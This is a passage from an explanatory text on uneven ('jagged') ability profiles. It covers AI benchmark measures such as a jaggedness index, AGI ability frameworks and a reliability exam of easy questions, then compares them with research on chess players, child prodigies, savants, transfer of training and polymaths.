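Two of the subtests each have 39 algebra problems about balanced scales with the same mathematical structure, but one presents them in words and the other in pictures. A gap between the two scores must therefore come mostly from reading the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90% in words and 69% in pictures, but the later Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97% in both.

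Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the unevenness may reflect limits built into the design of these models, but their newest results fit this conclusion poorly. The gap in algebra had closed, and accuracy at spotting what was missing from a picture had risen from 53% to 80% over six models, though they describe it as slow to improve. Some of the smaller differences are noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67% at reversing digits and 72% at sorting them, but each subtest had 18 questions, so the difference was one answer.

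A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a language model. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that tests for people assume the test-taker hasn't memorised thousands of books. A high vocabulary score may partly reflect how quickly a person learns, because people meet rare words only a few times, but a language model has seen them far more often.

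### A jaggedness index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to quantify unevenness.

A tester starts by choosing which kinds of ability to compare, and Morris and colleagues describe three options. *Cognitive abilities*, such as memory and reasoning, come from psychology and number only ten to twenty. But nobody has shown that a model's scores on tests of them predict its usefulness, and a list of human abilities may leave out things that only machines can do. *Practical skills*, such as writing and coding, mean more to users, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them, so any short selection is somewhat arbitrary. *Deployed impacts* are the tasks people use AI for. These may matter most to governments, but they change with the economy, and data on them arrive late.

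The next step is to compare the model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The humans can be a cross-section of adults or a group of experts. People have strengths and weaknesses too, so Morris and colleagues use averages over many people and call a model smooth if its pattern matches the human one. They also cut off any z above a limit such as 3, or below −3, so that one vastly superhuman score can't swamp the rest. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the *jaggedness index*:

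J = √( Σ(z − average z)² / N )

where N is the number of tasks. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly terrible system is perfectly smooth. The researchers illustrate the method with two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high school students, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples.

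| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between them. J fell by about 0.6 from one Gemini model to the next, so by this measure Gemini's profile became more even as it improved.

Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it shows how much the index depends on the tests. The average contestant got 6.24 questions right, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect score of 15 is only 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to that, but it had plenty of room to improve on the visual puzzles, where a perfect score is +1.57. Its profile was therefore almost bound to get smoother as it improved. A model that answered every question on both tests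 correctly would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47.

The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from contestants, who are much better at mathematics than most adults. If the baseline were ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would almost certainly reach the limit of +3, and its index would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

### Two lists of ten abilities

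Other proposals measure breadth by testing a fixed list of abilities. Their aim is to estimate how close AI is to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

Google DeepMind's version appeared in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. They propose three stages of testing:

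- Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and stay private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and outsiders should check them.
- Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
- For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

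A system below the median person on any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some things that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten, in their view, will probably do well in many real situations. Only one person in eleven would meet that standard if people's scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5.

Burnell and colleagues also want an estimate of uncertainty for each score. They warn about badly written tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and models that can give very different results when they repeat the same task. They prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use, although they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

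The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build tests for the framework.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already scored real models. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The ten abilities it tests come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test correlations. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

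| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

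GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, the ability to learn something in one conversation and still know it in a later one. The score for retrieval, which includes not making things up, did not improve between the two models.

These scores are old by the standards of the field. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table is a good example of an uneven profile, but it doesn't measure how uneven the models of December 2026 are.

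*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the ten abilities on the fixed list come from an existing theory, nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favourite system fails. It also notes that the score measures how many areas a system covers, not whether the system copes with unfamiliar conditions within an area.

The two lists also differ in what they count. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition and metacognition as separate categories. Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding other people's mental states as one part of reasoning and have no category for metacognition.

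### Ceiling and floor

All these profiles have one score per ability, but a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Its *ceiling* is what it can do at its best, for example in at least one of several attempts, and its *floor* is what it does every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure the low end of an AI system's capabilities, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions include an image and 432 are private.

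Testing variants of a problem matters because a model may solve it in one wording but not another. Mitchell describes an Apple study in which researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as saying that five of the kiwis someone picked were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse.

In Humanity's First Exam, a model passes a family of four questions on the strict measure only if it answers all four correctly on all four attempts. The looser measure gives credit for success within four attempts. Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family on the looser measure, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Across all 18, the gap between the loose and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so some models that could answer nearly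 all the questions did not do so reliably.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

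Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas gives misjudged positions, directions or paths as 31% and miscounted objects as 23%. Giving the models longer to reason helped much less with these than with text. Images appear in 58% of the questions, which explains part of the 73%, but vision is still overrepresented among the errors.

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to get each original question right, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt. The best models scored higher on a single try. Nobody seems to have given people the strict 16-answer test, so the exam doesn't show whether the best models are less consistent than people.

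The results also don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues started from embarrassing errors that people had shared on social media, and kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions where a failure would be shocking. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it selects questions that models are unusually likely to get wrong.

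### Which tasks to use

How weak a model appears in one area can depend almost entirely on the tasks used to test it. On the picture subtests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 80% and 97%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports results for the same model and five others on 85 visual questions that require repeated looking, such as counting tangled loops. None of the six got more than 10.6% right, while three people averaged 96.1%. Part of the difference is that the earlier subtests were multiple choice, so guessing would score about 20%. Still, someone who saw only one of these sets of results would conclude either that vision was nearly solved or that the models were almost blind.

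Questions that are hard for AI help developers find what to fix, but they are less useful for comparing models with people, because choosing questions that trip up models makes models look bad. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, instead establishes that ordinary people can reliably answer a question before testing models on it. Someone deciding whether to use a system for a particular job would do better to test it on a sample of tasks from that job, even if those tasks are dull.

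### Whose difficulty to use as the yardstick

Even with the tasks fixed, changing the scale can change which system looks more uneven. In an invented example, system A scores 90% on a spelling test and 50% on a puzzle test, while system B scores 78% and 80%. In raw scores, A is more uneven, with a gap of 40 points compared with 2 for B. People average 90% on spelling, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 50% on puzzles, with a standard deviation of 20. Relative to people, B is more uneven, because A is average on both tests while B is 3 standard deviations below average on spelling and 1.5 above on puzzles. AI models average 84% on spelling, with a standard deviation of 6, and 65% on puzzles, with a standard deviation of 15. Relative to AI models, A and B are equally uneven, because each is one standard deviation above average on one test and one below on the other.

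| Scale | A: spelling | A: puzzles | A: gap | B: spelling | B: puzzles | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 90 | 50 | 40 | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| Standard deviations from average person | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | +1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviations from average AI model | +1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | 2 |

All three rows are correct, though they differ on which model is more uneven. In percentages, A is very uneven and B is almost flat. Compared with people, A is perfectly even, because it matches the average person on both tests, and B is extremely uneven. Compared with other AI models, A and B are equally uneven in opposite directions.

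Percentages are the worst choice here, since they depend on how hard the test-writer made each test. Human difficulty is the right scale for predicting where users will be surprised, because they expect a system that can do what people find hard to manage what people find easy. It's also the scale most people have in mind when they call a system "jagged". Machine difficulty is better for choosing between systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that AI systems had profiles of broadly the same shape at different levels, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. Such systems are all jagged in much the same way when measured against people, but would look fairly flat when measured against one another. A later chapter covers whether they share a general factor.

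### Best or typical performance

The best of many attempts is the right measure when answers are easy to check. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can throw away the failed proofs and keep the one that works. The best attempt is also the right measure of danger, since someone trying to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once.

Typical or worst-case performance matters more when people act on each answer without checking it. Rojas notes that small error rates add up over a task with many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail more than half of 23-step tasks.

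### Average or worst score

The same kind of choice comes up across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with a severe weakness in an essential ability isn't general, however good its average. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

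M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest scores. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the result is 50 with p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), 18 with p = −1 (the harmonic mean), and 10 as p approaches minus infinity, where only the worst score counts.

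Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, based on an earlier version of the Hendrycks scores, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. He notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on a hard reasoning test. But that test measures one kind of reasoning, so the similarity is weak evidence that 24% is the right figure for general ability.

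The ordinary average suits a user who can give a system only the tasks it does well and keep the rest. The worst score suits a job that requires every ability on the list at once, as long as the list includes only abilities the job needs, since a system that can't hear music may still be excellent at accounting.

Strict averages are also very sensitive to scores near zero. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. A score of 1 out of 100 would have given about 39%.

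## What the other abilities of exceptional people look like

Psychologists have given sets of ability tests to chess players, child prodigies and *savants*, who have both a remarkable skill and a developmental condition such as autism. Chess players and prodigies tend to be above average on other abilities too, though usually by much less than in their own field. Most savants score well below average on IQ tests.

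### Chess players

Chess is convenient for this research because it has an objective measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A rating above 2000 usually counts as expert. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in total.

| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
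|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.22 |

Each of these abilities accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in chess skill. When the tests are regrouped by content, number tests have the highest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35, followed by verbal tests at 0.19 and tests of shapes and space at 0.13.

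The average correlation with full IQ was 0.10, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But that average came from six results, including one of −0.51 in a small group of elite young players. Without that result, the average is 0.24, similar to the correlations for the separate abilities.

Fluid reasoning correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. This seems to support the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that experts acquire ways of working that gradually make general ability unnecessary. However, the difference could be due to age, since all the adult players were ranked and most of the young ones weren't. It could also be due to how skill was measured, since researchers mostly used chess puzzles for unranked players and ratings for ranked ones. The narrower range of ratings among ranked players also lowered their correlation. Their ratings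 had a standard deviation of 148, compared with the 200 that Burgoyne and colleagues treat as normal. But this explains little of the gap, because the standard correction raises 0.14 only to about 0.19.

### Why a bright group can have a weak correlation inside it

Ericsson also suggested that scientists and other experts do well on intelligence tests because universities use similar tests to decide who gets the training. If this were the whole explanation, chess players would score no higher than anyone else, because nobody needs a test score to join a chess club.

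*Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) covers seven studies, with 485 people, that compared chess players with non-players of similar age. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on average, or about 7 IQ points, which puts the average player ahead of about 69% of non-players. Without the one study that hadn't matched the groups for education, the gap was 0.38. Seven studies are not many, and one matched the groups on general intelligence, which would hide some of the difference.

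Chess players are brighter than average, but among ranked players the brighter ones are only slightly better at chess. These findings can both be true if ability affects who takes up the game and sticks with it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten extra IQ points are worth 500 hours of practice. A beginner with an IQ of 130 then reaches tournament standard 1,500 hours sooner than one with an IQ of 100, and is less likely to give up on the way. Tournament players will therefore be brighter than average. But the players with an IQ of 100 who reach that standard have put in the extra hours, so they play about as well as the others.

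Practice and starting age vary enough to make up for a lot. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which chess players who started by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later. Other research found that players need at least about 3,000 hours of practice to become masters, while some practice for 20,000 hours without becoming one.

The elite young players with the correlation of −0.51 are an extreme case. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found in *Does chess need intelligence?* (2007) that the more intelligent children in this group practised less. The negative correlation among admitted students in the earlier college example arose the same way.

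A narrow range of intelligence among the players is a less likely explanation. In the five studies that reported full IQ, players averaged 120.5, and their scores varied almost exactly as much as the general population's, with a standard deviation of 14.8.

These figures suggest that a player three standard deviations above the average ranked player in chess skill should be about 0.14 × 3 = 0.42 standard deviations above that player in fluid reasoning, or about 6 points on an IQ-type scale. Adding the 7-point difference between players and non-players gives an IQ of about 113 if non-players average 100. Starting instead from the players' average IQ of 120.5 gives about 127. The first estimate is probably too low, because many of the non-players were well educated, and the second rests on only five studies. Both suggest that a chess champion is probably bright, but much less exceptional at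 reasoning than at chess.

### Child prodigies

Prodigies are so rare that psychologists have tested only small groups of them. *Child prodigy* (Ruthsatz and Urbach, 2012) reports on eight people aged 7 to 32 who had reached a professional standard very young, usually before they were ten. Seven took a full IQ test and scored between 108 and 147. All eight scored in the top 1% for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one task, they had to listen to a series of sentences and then repeat the last word of each.

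Some of the profiles were extremely uneven. One 15-year-old had earned money playing the violin since he was seven and had written the music for three films. He scored 149 for working memory but only 71 for visual-spatial ability, which is lower than the scores of 97% of people.

Ruthsatz, Ruthsatz-Stephens and Ruthsatz (2014), in *The cognitive bases of exceptional abilities in child prodigies by domain*, extended the research to 18 prodigies. Two articles, Scientific American's *The Mind of the Prodigy* and Scientific American's *What Makes a Prodigy?*, give the average scores:

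| Field | Prodigies | IQ | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 140 | 135 |
| Music | 8 | 129 | 148 |
| Art | 5 | 108 | 132 |

All five mathematics prodigies had IQs of at least 134, while none of the art prodigies scored above 116. So how much a childhood gift suggests about other abilities seems to depend on the field, although part of the difference comes from the IQ test, which includes quantitative reasoning. The art prodigies were below average in visual-spatial ability, with a mean score of 88. Ruthsatz and colleagues suggest that drawing well depends on noticing surface details, whereas doing well on the test depends on seeing the overall pattern.

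The researchers found the first eight prodigies through television programmes, the internet and referrals, and they had no comparison group of ordinary musicians or artists. So they could show that these prodigies had better memories than most people, but not that a remarkable memory separates prodigies from other children who play the violin a lot.

In *What Makes Musical Prodigies?*, Marion-St-Onge, Weiss and colleagues (2020) compared 19 current or former musical prodigies with 35 other musicians who had a similar amount of musical experience and 16 non-musicians. The groups' average IQs ranged from 113 to 120 and did not differ significantly. The prodigies also had no significant advantage in working memory, either for sounds and words or for positions in space.

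A study of this size could easily miss a five-point IQ difference between prodigies and other musicians, since the margin of error is about eight or nine points. But if the prodigies had averaged 148 for working memory, as in the earlier research, the difference would have been obvious. The two research teams used different tests and chose their prodigies differently. Marion-St-Onge and colleagues accepted anyone who had won a major competition or received special recognition before 14, so their prodigies may have been less extreme. Finding prodigies through television may also explain some of the earlier group's advantage in memory, since programmes probably favour children who can play long pieces from memory.

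The prodigies did differ from other musicians in their practice. By 14 they had practised for an average of 4,563 hours, more than twice as long as the other musicians who had started early. They were also more likely than those musicians to report being completely absorbed while practising. But about half the prodigies had practised no more than their peers between the ages of 6 and 14, so practice can't be the whole explanation. Marion-St-Onge and colleagues think prodigies probably have a predisposition for learning music in particular.

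Children whom psychologists classify as gifted because of high test scores are seldom outstanding at everything. In *The Cognitive Profile of Gifted Children Compared to Those of Their Parents*, every child scored in the gifted or moderately gifted range in at least one of four broad areas, but only 15.3% scored 120 or higher in all four. Since one high score was enough to qualify, the other scores were bound to be lower on average.

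### Savants

The psychiatrist Darold Treffert describes Leslie Lemke, a blind musician with a severe mental disability who, at 14, played back Tchaikovsky's first piano concerto after hearing it once in a television film. In *Savant Syndrome*, Treffert (2013) reports that most savants have IQs between 50 and 70, although a few score 125 or higher. Their skills are usually in music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial work, or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date).

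Treffert distinguishes three levels of skill. The most common is a *splinter skill*, such as memorising bus timetables or licence plates. *Talented* savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that stands out more clearly. *Prodigious* savants would be remarkable even without a disability. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Savant Syndrome*, Treffert puts the estimated number of prodigious savants worldwide at fewer than fifty as of 1991, which is under one person in 100 million.

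Lesser savant skills are much more common, but estimates vary. Treffert estimates that about one in ten autistic people have them, and one in 1,400 people with other mental disabilities. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites a rate of up to 37% among autistic people. That rate comes from *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009), a study that asked the parents of 137 autistic people about outstanding skills. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) notes that reports of such talents depend on the criteria researchers use. A parent may well count a skill that is outstanding only compared with the child's other abilities.

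Savants can create as well as reproduce. In a 1987 experiment that Treffert describes, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical invention than six other children with two years of musical training. So a person can have a rich and flexible skill in one field while struggling with most other things.

Treffert thinks savants are strong evidence for several separate intelligences. They do show that a high level of musical skill doesn't always require a high IQ, but this is consistent with the positive manifold, which allows for exceptions. Savants also can't be used to measure how strongly abilities correlate, because psychologists use the term only for people whose skill contrasts with their other abilities. Someone with the same musical gift and no disability would be called a prodigy or simply a good musician. IQ scores may also understate what savants can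 do, since many have difficulty with language and the tests rely heavily on it.

Comparing savants with other autistic people is more informative. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Bölte and Poustka that found no difference in standard intelligence between these groups, so among autistic people a savant skill seems to be almost no evidence of a higher or lower IQ. The savants Hughes and colleagues studied did report more sensory sensitivity, more obsessional behaviour and a stronger drive to look for rules and patterns than other autistic adults. Those traits might help someone learn several rule-based skills, but they are not the same as general intelligence.

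### Whether training one ability improves others

Chess players are brighter than non-players, perhaps because able people are more likely to take up chess, or perhaps because chess makes people more able. Comparing players with non-players can't show which explanation is right. That requires an experiment in which researchers teach chess to some people and not others, then test both groups on something else. If chess lessons improve people's mathematics, the effect is called *far transfer* because chess and mathematics have little in common.

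Sala and Gobet, in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools, with 5,221 participants. The average benefit was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was larger in mathematics than in reading. However, hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity. Children may try harder because they are doing something new with an enthusiastic teacher, in which case draughts might work as well as chess.

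A much larger trial in England found no such benefit. Jerrim and colleagues (2018), in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?*, randomly assigned 100 primary schools either to add 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils did no better in mathematics than the others. This makes a lasting effect from a school chess course unlikely, though a temporary one is still possible.

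The results for music are similar, though researchers disagree about them more. In *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020), Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies and found a small average benefit, which disappeared in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison group another activity. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data and argued that a small benefit remained. They also questioned whether music is so far from the other skills. For example, hearing fine differences in sound also helps with language, so an improvement in language might not be far transfer.

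Working-memory training has led to the same kind of dispute. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of one popular exercise and found a gain in reasoning of about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 87 publications and found that people got better at similar memory tasks, but found no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

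All these experiments may have been too short to show far transfer, which could take years. Thirty hours of chess is far less than the thousands a master puts in. *Investigating cognitive transfer within the framework of music practice* (Mosing et al., 2016) compared identical Swedish twins who had done different amounts of music practice over their lives. The twin who had practised more did not have a higher IQ. In general, people who practise more do have higher IQs, but this seems to be mostly because the same genes and family background affect both practice and IQ.

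Research on memory suggests why so little transfers. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon had a student practise repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by turning groups of digits into running times, which he knew well as a runner. When he was given letters instead, he could remember only about six. In *Perception in chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost vanished. Both experts had learned to recognise particular kinds of pattern, and this skill helped little with material that lacked those patterns.

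By contrast, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. School teaches many things, including reading and arithmetic, which intelligence tests partly draw on.

This evidence makes "able people take up chess" the better explanation. Ten years of practice will have made a champion far better at chess, but most of the champion's other abilities are ones they would have had anyway or learned separately.

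### Judgement outside one's own field

Experts often give opinions on subjects they haven't studied. In a 2019 article, "Epistemic Trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne names this practice and discusses examples. One is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs both the relevant evidence and the skills to interpret it. A trespasser lacks at least one of these, and may not know enough about the field to notice.

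Ballantyne considers several defences that a trespasser might offer. They might say that the other field has no relevant evidence, that evidence from their own field settles the question, or that their skills carry over. The experiments on transfer above are a reason to doubt the last defence when the fields have little in common, but it is more plausible when they share a method. For example, a statistician who has never studied medicine can spot a mistake in the analysis of a drug trial, but may not know whether the dose was sensible.

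Some questions also need expertise from more than one field. In 1980 the physicist and Nobel laureate Luis Alvarez proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, and most researchers now accept that the impact was at least a major cause. Alvarez was working well outside physics, but he had evidence and skills from his collaborators that he would have lacked on his own. They were his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists, who had measured unusual amounts of the metal iridium in a layer of clay.

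People sometimes say that laureates who take up strange ideas have "Nobel disease". Besides Pauling, the usual examples include Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for a way of copying DNA and later denied that HIV causes AIDS, and Luc Montagnier, who shared the medicine prize for discovering HIV and later claimed that DNA in water gives off electromagnetic signals.

These cases show that someone can do outstanding science and still make serious mistakes in judgement, but not that laureates are more likely than other people to make them. More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in science, so even a dozen notorious cases would be under 2% of them. Many more laureates have probably had odd beliefs that never made the news, but so have many other people. About a quarter of American adults tell pollsters they believe in astrology.

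A fair test would compare Nobel laureates with equally distinguished scientists who never won, counting strange public claims the same way for both. This would be difficult because journalists ask laureates about many subjects and report the answers, while a chemist without a prize can hold the same opinion unnoticed. The term "Nobel disease" also suggests that the prize causes the problem. Testing that would require comparing what laureates said before and after winning, allowing for age. The anecdotes are a good reason not to treat the prize as a qualification in a different field, but without these comparisons they don't justify trusting a laureate less than anyone else from outside that field.

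Not all of these cases involve trespassing on another field. Montagnier, a virologist, made claims about DNA from viruses and bacteria, which was close to his own subject. His example is a warning about one person's judgement more than about breadth.

### Polymaths

Some people excel in several fields. Herbert Simon, who ran the chess experiment with Chase, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. Two of Ruthsatz and Urbach's eight prodigies had changed fields. One was a musical prodigy by age five, turned to cooking at ten and won awards for his dishes. The other toured as lead guitarist of a well-known rock band at 17 and later showed his art in prestigious galleries. Two out of eight is a high proportion, but researchers are also more likely to notice a child who succeeds at a second thing.

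Polymaths would be rare even if nothing prevented people from using all their abilities. By the earlier formula, if two abilities correlate at 0.5, about one in 96 people at +4 on the first will also be at +4 on the second. With ten other fields, at most about one in ten would have that level of ability in at least one of them. Most of those people would never find out, because they would need years of training in the second field. The number of known polymaths is therefore a poor guide to how many people could have become one.

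The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman told Scientific American that the ideal experiment would have people who are already great in one field spend ten years trying to become great in another, all with the same support. For example, Mark Zuckerberg might learn to perform like Lady Gaga while she started a social network. Since that will never happen, Kaufman suggested a more modest version with college students who can't choose a subject. Some would study a subject that suited their talents and interests, and others would study one picked at random. Researchers would follow them for at least ten years after graduation to see whether the match or general intelligence mattered more.

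The best-known evidence for polymathy among exceptional people comes from scientists' hobbies. *Arts Foster Scientific Success* (Root-Bernstein, Allen and colleagues, 2008) searched biographies, autobiographies and obituaries for arts and crafts that scientists had practised as adults. Nobel laureates were more likely to have such a hobby than members of the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences, who were in turn more likely to have one than ordinary scientists or the American public. Many of the scientists said their hobbies had helped their work.

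The comparison with ordinary scientists is weak because their data come from a 1936 survey, whereas the information about laureates comes from detailed accounts of their lives. A busy chemist filling in a questionnaire may leave out a hobby, such as painting watercolours, that a biographer would mention. Comparing laureates with academy members is fairer, since the sources are similar, though laureates probably still get longer biographies. Having a hobby also doesn't imply being good at it, so a physics prize may be a reasonable clue that someone plays the violin, but not that they play it well. Even so, the results count against the idea that great scientists usually have no interests or skills outside the laboratory.

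## Whether prodigies become leading adults

Parents and teachers often expect a child prodigy, who is far ahead of other children at one thing, to have an outstanding career. Researchers can test this by following gifted children into adulthood and counting how many reach the top, or by starting with top adults and looking up how they did as children. The two methods seem to give opposite answers because a top child can be far more likely than other children to become a top adult, even though most top adults weren't top children.

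### How many top performers are the same people

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 data sets on 34,839 adults who had performed at the top international level, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. It concludes that the best young performers and the best adult performers are mostly different people. Of the junior athletes who compete internationally, 82% never do so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals hadn't done so as juniors. By the paper's measure, the two groups are nearly 90% different. The figure is about the same for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and for top secondary school pupils and top university students in Britain. It is 99% for children in the top 1% for mental ability and adults in the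 top 5% for earnings.

To see how the measure works, suppose 100 athletes compete internationally at both ages. If they are 18% of the junior internationals, there must be 556 juniors. If they are 28% of the senior internationals, there must be 357 seniors. That makes 813 different people, once we avoid counting the 100 twice, and 100 out of 813 is about 12%. In general, if p is the share of top juniors who become top seniors, and q is the share of top seniors who were top juniors,

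overlap = 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1)

The legend to the paper's graphs gives the same formula rearranged, as p / (1 + p(1 − q)/q). For international athletes, the formula gives about 12% and the paper reports 13%, a difference that rounding in the 18% and 28% is enough to explain. The formula also reproduces the 7.2% overlap reported in the same team's earlier review of sport, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2023). In that review, 10.8% of international juniors aged about 17 reached international level as seniors, and 18% of senior internationals had been international juniors.

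This measure makes groups look very different even when many people belong to both. If half of top juniors became top seniors, and half of top seniors had been top juniors, the groups would still count as 67% different.

Unequal group sizes lower the overlap further. Among 10,000 people, 100 are in the top 1% for childhood ability and 500 are in the top 5% for earnings. Even if all 100 of the ablest children became top earners, the overlap would be only 100 out of 500, or 20%. If ability and earnings were unrelated, we would expect five people to be in both groups and 595 to be in at least one, an overlap of 0.8%. The same calculation for the other pairs of groups, using the approximate sizes in the paper, gives:

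| Early group | Adult group | Reported overlap | Overlap by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in ability at 12 | Top 5% of earners | 1% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Elite British school (1%) | Top 5% of earners | 8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Top 6.7% at secondary school | Elite British university (5%) | about 10% | 2.9% | 75% |
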